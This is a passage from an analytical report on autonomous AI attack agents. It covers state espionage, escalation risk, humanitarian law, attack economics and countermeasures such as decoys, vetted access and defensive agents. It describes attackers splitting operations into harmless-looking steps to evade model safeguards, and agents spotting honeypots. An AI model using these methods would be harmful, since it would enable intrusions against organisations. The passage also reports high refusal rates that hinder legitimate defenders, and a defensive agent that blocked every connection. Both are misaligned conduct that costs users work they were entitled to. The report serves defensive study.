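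States also have to worry about exposure. An exploit that defenders capture reveals one flaw and perhaps some programming habits. An agent's memory files can reveal much more. GTG-10007's contained target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions. Analysts learned about the operations against Taiwan and Thailand, and about exploit_agent, from files that the operators had left on the open internet. Using a commercial model also exposes an operation to the model's provider. Anthropic could describe GTG-20006's targets, methods and malware by name because the group did so much of its work through Claude. States can avoid this by running open-weight models privately, but those models lag several months behind the best commercial ones.

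The third restraint is fear of escalation, in which each side answers the other with something more serious until neither can easily stop. States have hacked each other for decades and have rarely ended up in a serious crisis. The Just Security article gives some of the credit to the humans in charge, who calibrate an operation and can pause it, redirect it or call it off. An agent that seldom contacts headquarters is harder to call off, so the feature that makes it stealthy also weakens this control. (The separate danger that operators lose control altogether doesn't have to arise for escalation to happen.)

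### How an intrusion could reach nuclear systems

Suppose one nuclear-armed state wants to know how a rival would move its troops in a crisis. It puts an agent into the rival's military transport network with orders to find the plans and keep its access for as long as possible. The people giving the orders don't mention nuclear weapons because they aren't thinking about them.

Some military communications and warning systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a condition strategists call entanglement. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's password, tries it elsewhere and gets into a communications server that also relays messages to a missile base. A human operator with the right briefing might recognise the server and leave, but the agent may see only a name and a software version and record it as one more useful machine.

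Now the rival's defenders discover the intrusion. They can see that someone controls a machine that carries nuclear orders, but not why. An intruder who can copy messages can often block them too, so spying and preparation for a first strike can look the same. If the rival's leaders fear they might soon be unable to order retaliation, they have a reason to disperse their missiles or raise their alert level at once.

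The first state sees missiles moving. It may not know that its own agent is the cause, because the agent reports rarely and recorded nothing unusual. Its generals think the movement looks like preparation for an attack, and they raise their own alert. Both sides are now reacting to a threat that neither intended, with little time to find out what happened. Even a truthful explanation ("our software went there by itself") would be hard to believe.

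Several things can interrupt this chain. The most sensitive systems may have no connection to the transport network. The agent's makers can give it a list of places to avoid, though that works only if they know what the rival uses each server for. Leaders can also call each other. According to the Just Security article, the scenario is improbable but would be very damaging, and states will still want to avoid escalation.

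However, a state could make each operation safer and still face a greater overall risk if it ran many more of them. If, for illustration, one operation in 10,000 accidentally reached a system tied to nuclear forces, a state running 100 operations a year would have about a 1% chance of at least one such accident that year. If cheap agents let it run 10,000, the chance would be about 63%. Most of these accidents would lead to nothing, and many would go unnoticed.

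### What the law covers

Existing law applies to attack agents, although it predates them. The UN Charter restricts the use of force between states whatever the weapon. A state is responsible for the actions of its own agencies and of private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The doubts about GTG-10007 therefore matter legally. China would be responsible for the students taking records from a Southeast Asian government agency if they were following a ministry's orders, but probably not if they were acting on their own.

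Most of the operations investigators have described were spying, which international law doesn't generally forbid. Governments and scholars disagree about whether an intrusion that only copies data violates the victim state's sovereignty. France has said that penetrating its systems can do so, while Britain has said that it sees no specific rule to that effect. Agents make this disagreement more important because they make such intrusions cheaper.

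In 2015, UN member states endorsed voluntary norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. The Just Security article proposes that states declare that these norms cover autonomous agents and promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems. It considers a complete ban unrealistic because the incentives are strong, earlier attempts at cyber arms control achieved little, and states still have no binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. It also recommends that the US government require senior approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations. However, an official can approve only what is known at launch, and the agent chooses many of its methods, and perhaps some of its targets, afterwards.

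The same difficulty appears in the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether hackers do so became a practical question with Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army", which had about 300,000 subscribers on Telegram within weeks of the 2022 invasion. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, support one side against the other, and cause the harm directly. The harm is direct if the act causes it in one step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.

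Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that the last condition breaks down when a civilian launches an autonomous agent. They compare three volunteers:

| What the civilian does | Who makes the decisions that cause harm | Result under the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Has a chatbot draft an attack script, edits it and runs it | The civilian | Direct participation |
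| Approves each step that an agent proposes | The civilian | Direct participation |
| Gives a group of agents a broad goal and leaves | The agents | Indirect, so the civilian keeps protection |

The third volunteer's act doesn't cause the harm in one step, because the agents make many decisions in between. It also isn't part of a coordinated operation in the required sense, because that rule assumes other human participants. The guidance therefore groups the volunteer with weapons researchers and factory workers, even though the volunteer may have done more damage than either. Saito and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of the rule.

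The guidance already covers mines and booby traps. Someone who lays a mine takes a direct part in hostilities, however long it lies there and whoever steps on it. Saito and colleagues argue that this rule doesn't carry over to every agent, because the person who laid the mine had already fixed everything it would do. They think the law should therefore consider how much a person has decided by the time the agent starts. An agent told to disable one named radar station is close to a mine, but an order to weaken the enemy's air defences leaves most of the decisions to the agent.

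Their distinction is persuasive, but it is a matter of degree, and lawyers need a clear threshold, which courts and armies might set in different places. Timing is also a problem, because civilians lose their protection only while they are taking part in hostilities, and an agent may keep attacking for weeks after the person who launched it has gone back to an ordinary job. If participation lasts as long as the agent runs, an enemy could lawfully target that person at home, but if it ends at launch, the person regains protection before the attack has properly begun.

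Contractors and volunteers who launch an agent during a war may not know whether they have become lawful targets. Soldiers largely avoid this uncertainty, because an enemy may lawfully attack them whether or not they are at a keyboard. American policy could put more people in this position, since the White House wants to give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The Congressional Research Service listed questions Congress would have to settle first, including who vets the companies, who approves their targets and who pays when something goes wrong.

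## Why might defences designed for human attackers fail?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that computer security has depended for more than a decade on a shortage of skilled attackers. Breaking into a particular company took expertise and effort, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. Companies also came to expect that an intruder would need hours or days to do serious damage, and that security staff could recognise an attack by the attacker's tools or level of skill.

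The dental wholesaler relies on all of this. Its contractor works part-time, its owners doubt that a hacker would spend a week on them, and its security product scans for known signatures.

### Time to respond

CrowdStrike calculated that in 2024 criminals took 48 minutes on average to get from the first machine in a network to a second. Sophos, another security company, found that intruders typically took about 11 hours to make their first attempt on the domain (the system of accounts that controls a company's Windows machines) and about three days to steal data. A company whose staff read the alerts every morning couldn't stop intruders from reaching a second machine, but it had a fair chance of preventing the theft.

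The PaperCut attacks at the end of August 2026 left defenders much less time. GreyNoise recorded stolen credentials within a minute of the start of the main wave, and break-ins at 78 organisations within the first hour. At one American high school, the attacker went from entry to full control of the domain in seven minutes.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes an even shorter attack. Agents searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for secrets that programs use to log in to other services. One agent found such a secret, logged in as the program it belonged to, and was copying data from the victim's online store of passwords and keys five minutes after starting its search. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), the agent's first requests failed because they used the wrong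 version of the service's interface, and it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

The five minutes are counted from the start of the search, when the secret could already have been public for months. The case shows how quickly an agent can use a leaked key once it starts looking for one, but not how soon after a leak it will start looking.

| Step | Typical human intruder, 2024 | Agent cases, 2026 |
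|---|---|---|
| Reach a second machine | 48 minutes | No comparable figure |
| Control the domain | About 11 hours to the first attempt | 5 to 144 minutes to success, at 12 PaperCut victims |
| Steal data | About 3 days | 5 minutes from the start of the search, in one case |

The table exaggerates the difference because it compares typical human cases with some of the fastest agent cases. The attacker also started with an advantage, because PaperCut's software runs by default with the highest privileges on a Windows machine, usually one that belongs to the domain. Even so, the attacker took control of the domain at only 12 of the 395 organisations, partly because nobody followed up many of the break-ins for days.

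Other agents have been no faster than people. The security company Kaspersky investigated attacks that used CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers established themselves in two minutes but needed three to four days to take over the network, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*. Lohn (2025) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that AI can do little to speed up some parts of an attack. Network scans were already automatic, encrypting a disk takes the same time whether a person or an AI starts it, and phishing only works once somebody clicks on the message.

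The biggest change is in the shortest time a defender has to plan for. If the wholesaler's contractor checks the alerts twice a week, both an 11-hour intrusion and a seven-minute one will usually be over before he looks. The difference matters more to a company with its own security staff, who could have stopped the slower intruder.

Companies also have less time before an attack begins. PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August. Researchers used AI to make working exploits within a day, and attacks on hundreds of organisations followed four days after the advisory, according to OKDIARIO's summary of Google's findings. According to GreyNoise's timeline, the attacker did not download the patched and unpatched versions until the afternoon of 31 August, and broke into a real server less than four hours later. An attacker who had started on the day of the advisory could probably have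 struck that evening.

Defenders also appear to have more flaws to deal with, based on Google's counts. Disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, Help Net Security reported, and attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. But August was unusual, as Google's average for 2026 was 11 a month. If that average covers January to August, as the other figures do, January to July averaged only about nine a month.

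The counts also don't show how many of these flaws AI found. Security companies may have become better at noticing zero-days, and defenders also use AI to look for flaws, which adds to the disclosures. Whatever the cause, the contractor has to install more patches in less time.

### Which targets are worth attacking?

A criminal who wants to make money has a simple calculation to do. Suppose a successful break-in is worth V to the criminal, an attempt costs c, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. The average profit from an attempt is then pV − c, so attacking pays when

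pV > c, or equivalently V > c ÷ p

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, one success costs c ÷ p on average, including the failed attempts. It isn't worthwhile for an attacker to pursue a target worth less than that.

The CAIRN campaign that Reuters reported allows a rough estimate of the break-even value. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens for roughly 1,200 attempts and 100 break-ins. That is about $4 an attempt with an 8% chance of success, so the break-even value is $4 ÷ 0.08 = $50. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian-language article, gives averages for all the groups watched by NorForge, the security company that found the campaign. Those averages, about $5 a task and 10% success, also give $50.

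Suppose a human intruder spends two days attacking a small company, values that time at $1,000 and succeeds one time in five. The break-even value is then $5,000. The inputs in this table are invented, but the break-even values follow from the rule.

| Target | Value to a criminal | Worth a human's time (over $5,000)? | Worth an agent's (over $50)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned hobby site, usable for spam | $20 | No | No |
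| Small online shop, for resale of the access | $300 | No | Yes |
| Dental wholesaler's payroll and customer records | $3,000 | No | Yes |
| Hospital group that might pay a ransom | $200,000 | Yes | Yes |

The agent changes the answer only for the two targets in the middle, which had been safe because they were dull.

The $50 is an estimate of the cost of the tokens used, not a confirmed bill, as TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes. It is probably too low because it leaves out servers, the operator's time and the risk of prison. If those added $20 to each attempt, the threshold would rise to $300 and the small shop would only just break even. However, a criminal who runs agents on stolen AI access pays less than the listed price for tokens.

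Some of the known victims fit this pattern. The home appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the hack had hit a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was looking into a possible attack on a website run by an outside vendor. A successful break-in took roughly 23 hours, and few human hackers would have spent that long on either site. Another criminal used CAIRN and two other agent tools to break into at least 27 companies, mainly online retailers, and steal more than 600,000 unexpired payment card records, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). That is about 22,000 cards per company, so at $50 a break-in, the thief would have to earn only about a quarter of a cent per card to cover the cost.

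In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, the independent researcher Koch (2026) forecasts the same for Germany's mid-sized companies, many of which had looked too small to justify a tailored attack. Victims can lose far more than V, the value the attacker gains. Koch cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 57% of small and medium-sized firms said a security incident could well put them out of business.

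Spies don't need to make a profit, but they have limited staff. Unit 42 found that someone using CAIRN ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got access or data at 10 of them. It suspects that one operator or a small team was collecting intelligence for China. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that four of the targets worked on human rights or in civil society. A spy agency might once have decided that it couldn't spare anyone for them. People still did some of the preparation. One task came with a supplier's gateway addresses and shared passwords already filled in.

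Even when a break-in takes little work, someone still has to sell the access, negotiate the ransom or read the stolen files. The PaperCut attacker left many victims alone for days after getting in, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the operator of the CAIRN campaign had stolen anything. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to take over much of this work too, by reading a victim's documents and working out what would hurt the victim most. The criminal who used Claude to set ransoms in 2025 had already delegated some of it.

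### Weaknesses that nobody had time to look for

The shortage of labour also protected weaknesses that were hard to find. Developers often delete a password from their code after publishing it by mistake, but the repository keeps every earlier version, and a human attacker would rarely read through years of them. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such secrets, hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository, some of them in old versions or side branches, and set an ARTEX agent to work on it. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 13 seconds, even when the instructions hadn't mentioned credentials, according to a Help Net Security article that GitGuardian sponsored. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test covers only the search.

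Obscure software has had similar protection. On 8 September, someone gave CAIRN agents a list of addresses at universities in East Asia and told them to take control of a machine. After failing for most of a day, the agents found a zero-day in an open-source program that applies AI to medical images. They went from mapping the program's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Amazon's threat intelligence team, which investigated the case, concluded that nobody had told the agents what to try next.

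Before AI agents, an attacker would have had little reason to study a program with few users, because an exploit for it would have worked in few places. Zhuo and colleagues call such systems the "long tail" and expect agents to make them worth attacking.

### How retries add up

An attacker whose attempts each have only a 2% chance of success will probably get in if it can make enough of them. If 100 attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once. At the CAIRN campaign's $4 an attempt, this would cost $400. The odds are already slightly better than even after 35 attempts.

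Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the next. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that attempts in older automated attacks weren't independent. Every copy of a worm tries the same thing, so the copies typically all succeed or all fail against any one target. If a 2% success rate means that two companies in a hundred have a certain hole, an attacker who tries to exploit it 100 times at a company without the hole still has no chance.

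Repeated attacks by an agent vary more than those of a worm but less than those of a hundred different hackers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's Zero Energy network, so running it again would probably have helped an attacker little. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, so repeated attempts there would have improved an attacker's chances.

The attack on the universities shows both patterns. At one university, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. If each combination had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of working, at least one would have worked about 95% of the time, but none did. More guesses of the same kind add little when people's passwords aren't on the list. The agents got in only when they tried something quite different.

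An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can also have a better chance of success than if each attempt were independent. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files from the PaperCut attacker's server. The files record analyses of what had failed, changes to the code and waves of retries.

Lohn's model shows how much learning is worth. Suppose a company has two defences, and an attempt has a 2% chance of beating either one. An attacker who starts afresh each time has to beat both in the same attempt. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. An attacker who remembers how to beat each defence can take them one at a time. The average number of failures before both have fallen is

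n(1 − p) ÷ p = 2 × 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 98

where n is the number of defences and p the chance of beating one. Learning has cut the work by a factor of about 25.

But each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. If the defender detects 5% of attempts, the chance that 98 attempts all go unseen is 0.95 to the power of 98, or less than 1%. If the defender detects only 0.5%, the chance is about 61%. This calculation assumes that somebody responds to a detection by removing the attacker and repairing whatever was broken. At the wholesaler, a warning could sit in a log until the contractor's next visit.

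Extra layers of defence help more than one might expect. Against independent attempts, Lohn gives the chance L of at least one breach as

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where N is the number of attempts. Five layers that each fail half the time will let in at least one of 100 attempts about 96% of the time. With ten such layers, the figure drops to about 9%. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in the number of attacks. The layers have to fail independently too, though, and in real companies they often don't. The wholesaler's administrator password opened both the gateway and the file server, so two layers were really one.

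### Recognising an attack

A malware signature is useful only if the attacker reuses the same malware, and the Russian-speaking group GTG-20006 had its agents rebuild its malware to avoid reusing the same version. Sophos (2026) describes another attacker whose agents tried ways to get past the security software on individual machines far faster than a human developer could.

Addresses have become a weaker clue for the same reason. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents in the six-hour credential theft kept switching addresses and worked from their first victim's cloud. Blocking those addresses could therefore have blocked a legitimate company. When an agent logs in with a real key, as in Microsoft's five-minute case, there may be no malicious program for a signature to match.

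Security teams also judge attackers by their apparent skill. They take an attacker who adapts patiently and uses a new exploit for a well-funded professional, and one who sends thousands of clumsy requests for an amateur they can safely ignore. Agents make both inferences less reliable. In the CAIRN campaign, agents whose operator had given them fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions broke into one large company after hours of trial and error. Snorre Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who found the campaign, was impressed. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters, using the slang for beginners who run other people's tools.

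The opposite mistake, dismissing ARTEX traffic as the work of amateurs, may be more dangerous. A team might make it because the framework is free, popular and conspicuous. But Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reports that its users include Salt Typhoon, the Chinese espionage group that broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies and intercepted calls.

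The last chance to recognise an attack usually falls to a person reading alerts. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, and a five-minute theft could be over before the analyst finishes the current one. The queue is probably also getting longer. CrowdStrike found that alerts triggered by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by humans, according to Forkast. That growth rate doesn't show how many such alerts there are, and employees' harmless coding assistants may trigger some of them. Still, when agents attack 1,200 sites and fail at 1,100, every failed attack can produce alerts, and at first it looks much like a successful one.

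The hundreds of non-working exploits that followed October's PHP patches also created work for researchers, who had to check each one. A public exploit used to be a useful sign that a flaw was urgent, because somebody had taken the trouble to write it. Now a model can produce a plausible fake in minutes, while a researcher has to build a test system to find out whether it works. Checking 300 exploits at half an hour each would take 150 hours. A company can avoid most of this checking by installing the patch, but companies that have to choose between patches can no longer rely on public exploits, which were one of their better guides to urgency.

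### The noise that agents make

The strongest evidence against the concern that these defences will fail comes from the attacks themselves. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes how Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft associates with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to try passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts. The attempts produced more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. By default, ARTEX does nothing to hide its activity. It sends bursts of varied requests, retries immediately and moves between stages of an attack faster than any person could. An attacker can easily change an address or a program's name, but this behaviour is much harder to disguise. The NCSC and Google have both concluded that current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed.

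Attacking agents mostly exploit old weaknesses. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new techniques. Unit 42 found that the CAIRN operator got in through weak passwords, faulty login checks and flaws that had been public for years, and concluded that AI had increased the volume of attacks but not their complexity. Sophos largely agreed, and described the evidence for entirely new types of attack as limited. The medical imaging zero-day is one of the exceptions, and the agents reached it only after failing for most of a day.

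Ordinary controls have also worked. PaperCut servers patched by 31 August were safe from that campaign's exploits. The attack failed against one server behind Cloudflare's web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. One of the attacker's three routes to control of a domain relied on two Windows flaws from 2021, which a victim could have patched nearly five years earlier. GreyNoise concluded that basic hardening still matters. At the university, reasonable passwords withstood 30,000 guesses.

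Defences designed for human attackers fail mainly when they rely on the attacker being slow, expensive or familiar. A strong password relies on none of these, so it works whether a human or an AI agent is guessing.

This counterargument is weaker for companies like the wholesaler. An attacker's noise helps defenders only if someone notices it, and Koch points out that smaller firms often have no one watching their systems around the clock. Storm-0940 made 151,000 mistakes and still went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

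The published cases are also a biased sample. Amazon and NorForge found the CAIRN attacks because the operators had left their control panels open to the internet, and Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. Operators who are careless with their own servers are probably also careless about hiding their attacks. More careful operators are less likely to appear in published reports, so these cases may make agents look easier to catch than they are.

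Google and the NCSC both expect future frameworks to be stealthier, but stealth slows an attack down. If Storm-0940 had tried one password a minute to avoid attention, its 151,000 guesses would have taken 105 days. An agent doesn't get bored and costs almost nothing while it waits, so some attackers will accept the delay, which would give defenders back much of the time that agents had taken away.

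## What works against an autonomous attacker?

The March 2026 report that introduced the HACCA sorts countermeasures by four aims: to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, defend likely targets, detect agents at work, and disrupt their operations. It proposed many of them as ideas for further research, and some are now in use or have been tested.

| Aim | Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
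| Delay | Securing model weights | Mostly proposals |
| Delay | Vetted access | In use; nobody has published its effect |
| Delay | Blocking requests and banning accounts | In use against real attackers |
| Defend | Automated discovery and repair of flaws | Tested in a competition and on government code |
| Defend | Network separation and strong logins | Tested on ranges and in real attacks |
| Detect | Decoys for agents | Tested in laboratories; one caught a real agent's instructions |
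| Detect | Behavioural signs | Seen in real attacks; reliability unknown |
| Detect and disrupt | Defensive agents | Tested on ranges |
| Disrupt | Cutting off keys and accounts | In use |
| Disrupt | Identity checks on agents' computing and payments | Proposals |
| Disrupt | Misleading input | Tested in laboratories and on ARTEX |

### Keeping the best models from attackers

A model's weights are the large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer's monitoring or account bans. RAND's study lists 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger class of thief. One of the simpler measures is a cap on outgoing traffic. If a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the cap leaves a thief 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 200 days, and by then the developer has probably released something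 better. The cap also hinders staff who have good reasons to move data, and a thief could get around it by compressing the file or recruiting an employee. Securing the weights delays attackers only until someone publishes an equally capable model, a gap that AISI in July put at four to seven months.

Vetted access limits the riskiest abilities to users the developer has checked. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models block plainly harmful requests, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. Requests that either an attacker or a defender might make go through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep working. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), in August the company gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6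 Sol, days after delaying the release of Astra because of its hacking ability.

The restrictions also hinder defenders outside these schemes. Axios reported that many had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. If the dental wholesaler's contractor asks a model whether an attacker could exploit the gateway, his request looks much like an attacker's. Criminals can get around the restrictions by stealing a vetted user's login or by attacking the companies that have early access, as GTG-50020 did. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, perhaps because the restrictions work, or perhaps because criminals haven't needed those models.

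An AI company has to notice an attacker before it can ban one, and the obvious clues are poor. Among the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, users' technical skill and the number of techniques they used correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be perfect). Lateral movement was the best marker. Users who attempted it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 overall, though part of that gap exists because the score gives lateral movement extra weight. Anthropic is now developing signals for whole sequences of actions, such as an agent running many steps alone and changing direction after a result.

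Zhuo and colleagues doubt that such safeguards can hold, because attackers can split an operation into harmless-looking steps, as GTG-1002 did, or switch to an open-weight model. Sequence monitoring could help detect split operations, but it wouldn't help when attackers switch to open-weight models.

### Finding flaws is not fixing them

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. Competing systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 86% and patched 68%, at an average of 45 minutes and $152 per task. Planted flaws make results easy to mark, but they may differ from the mistakes that programmers make. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 fixes to real open-source projects in its first six months.

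The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly workshops in June 2026, in which teams from nine UK public bodies used frontier models to search the government's published code. The centre, which the NCSC runs with the science ministry, supplied the models and let the teams build their own tools. One team put each project through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then used models to work out which results an attacker could combine.

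The teams reported 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. One of the most serious would have let an outsider run code in a key digital service's build system just by posting a comment on a public page. Departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 leaves out the time of the staff who checked the findings, which was scarce because agents produced candidates far faster than people could validate them. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place, so 407 overstates the number of new discoveries. Still, the trial is better evidence than a benchmark because the code was in use. In a similar two-week exercise, AISI used models to help find and fix several real faults in a test version of its own cloud platform.

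In both cases the people who found the flaws could also repair them. The wholesaler has to wait for its suppliers' patches and then for its contractor. The average number of published flaws open on its systems is

open flaws = new patches per month × months to install each one

With one important patch a month and a two-month delay in installing it, the wholesaler has two open flaws on average. If AI triples the rate of discovery and the contractor gets no faster, that rises to six. Each patch also helps attackers find the flaw it repairs, as exploit_agent showed, so the extra discoveries can leave the wholesaler worse off for a while. If the contractor installed patches within two days, the average would drop to 0.2 even at the tripled rate.

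Many larger organisations are slow to fix known flaws. Verizon's 2024 breach report found that they took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while attackers took five days on average to start using a newly published flaw. Finding flaws faster helps defenders most when the software's maker installs the fix itself, as with a cloud service or a browser that updates automatically.

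### Separate networks and strong logins

Network separation divides a company's systems so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the next. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set an attack agent running Claude Opus 4.6 against a simulated network of 30 machines with no defenders. The agent took over all ten web servers and went on to all ten employee machines. It got nothing from the ten databases, because the separation left only one route to them, through a service the agent never detected.

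This kind of separation depends partly on luck, since a better agent might have found the service. The two Astra models got through Zero Energy despite its separate directories. Separation also takes staff time, because every legitimate connection between the parts needs a rule.

The evidence that strong logins help is more consistent. On a simulated company network, the same agent took over 11 machines in just over four hours using default and reused passwords and the company's own administration tools, without exploiting any software flaws. On another range, strong passwords and limits on repeated guesses kept it out for four hours and 39 minutes, even though the AI defender had put its blocking rules on the wrong machine.

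After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to take services off the internet where possible, fix flaws within hours and disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. He also recommended passkeys, which replace a password with a cryptographic key on the user's device, so an agent has no password to guess. Passkeys don't prevent the theft of session tokens. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

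Lohn gives a rule of thumb for how many layers a defender needs against attackers who learn from their failures:

nd ÷ p − ln(N) > 1

Here n is the number of defences, d the chance of detecting each attempt, p the chance that an attempt beats one defence, and N the number of attackers. The left side should be a few units above 1. With 15 defences, p and d both at 5%, and 100,000 attackers, the left side is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, and the chance that anyone gets through undetected is just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million. Few companies have 15 defences that fail independently, but the formula shows why detection is worth paying for even when each defence is weak.

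### Decoys that agents fall for

A honeypot on the open internet attracts every kind of scanner. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Symantec's honeypot, which captured an attack agent's instructions, received requests from tens of thousands of addresses. A decoy inside a company's network gives a clearer signal of an attack, because employees have no reason to open it. In an earlier study led by Singer, AI attackers directed about 90% of their commands at decoys.

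Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, designed decoys that also help identify an attacking agent's model and scaffold. In one, a service offers valuable keys, but the visitor must first name its model, write explanatory text and wait for a slow response. If the agent gives a false name, its writing style can still identify the model. How it handles the delay helps identify the scaffold. Passwords help too, because some scaffolds censor them before the model reads them, which becomes visible when the agent tries to log in with the censored version.

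These decoys identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases and, in a separate experiment, the right scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give false names, the models' writing still helped to identify them. Defenders could use this method to link attacks on different companies or to rehearse against the model they had identified. However, the researchers ran all the attacking agents themselves, and the method needs samples from every model it is meant to recognise, so defenders would have to update it constantly.

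Decoys can also waste an attacker's resources. *Honeyval* (2026) used models to run fake websites that invented a believable answer to each request. These decoys kept most attack agents occupied for significantly longer than a decoy with fixed responses did, and in most pairings the decoy cost less to run than the agent. The difference in cost matters less if the attacker is using a stolen API key, because someone else pays for the agent.

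Attackers are likely to adapt by checking for decoys such as honeypots before they attack. Pasquini and colleagues found that one penetration-testing agent recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed what to look for, and 19% of the time without the list. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes an agent that screens machines before connecting, ranks those that pass, and leaves if one looks fake once it has connected. Many decoys are easy to spot. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a search that used known identifiers to find more than 21,000 open-source honeypots on the internet. But an agent that avoids anything suspicious will also skip some real machines, and the checks slow it down.

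Defenders can also look for machine-like behaviour on real systems, such as Storm-0940's bursts of failed logins. Agents may keep leaving visible signs of their activity for some time. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection was 52%, only one point higher than the older model's. The evasion scores come from fewer than 22 short challenges, so they are weak evidence that evasion has reached a limit.

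Real attacks are so rare that any behavioural sign of one is hard to use. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% related to true attacks. At the low end, that is two or three real alerts a day. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Behaviour is also weak evidence of who sent the agent. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), agents imitated known hacking groups, and an attacker could do the same to mislead investigators.

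### Attack agents against live defenders

Defensive agents try to act on an alert before a person could read it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran their attack agent on four networks with and without such defenders, using Opus 4.6 on both sides. On the first two networks, each machine held a flag and each run lasted an hour. On the other two, which were larger, they counted the machines the attacker fully controlled.

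| Network | Defender | Attacker's result without it | Attacker's result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One agent guarding one server | 6 flags | 4 flags |
| 6 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 6 flags | None |
| 30 machines | One agent guarding one machine | 20 flags | 18 to 21 flags |
| 30 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 20 flags | None |
| Company, about 20 machines | Team of agents | 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes |
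| Two organisations, about 15 machines | Team of agents | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over five sessions | None in 6 hours 53 minutes |

A defensive agent guarding one machine made little difference because the attacker went around it. A defensive agent in charge of the whole network stopped the attack completely, for $1.31 in model fees on the 30-machine network, but it did so by blocking connections until every server was unreachable. A real company would have lost its website and email, which the test did not penalize.

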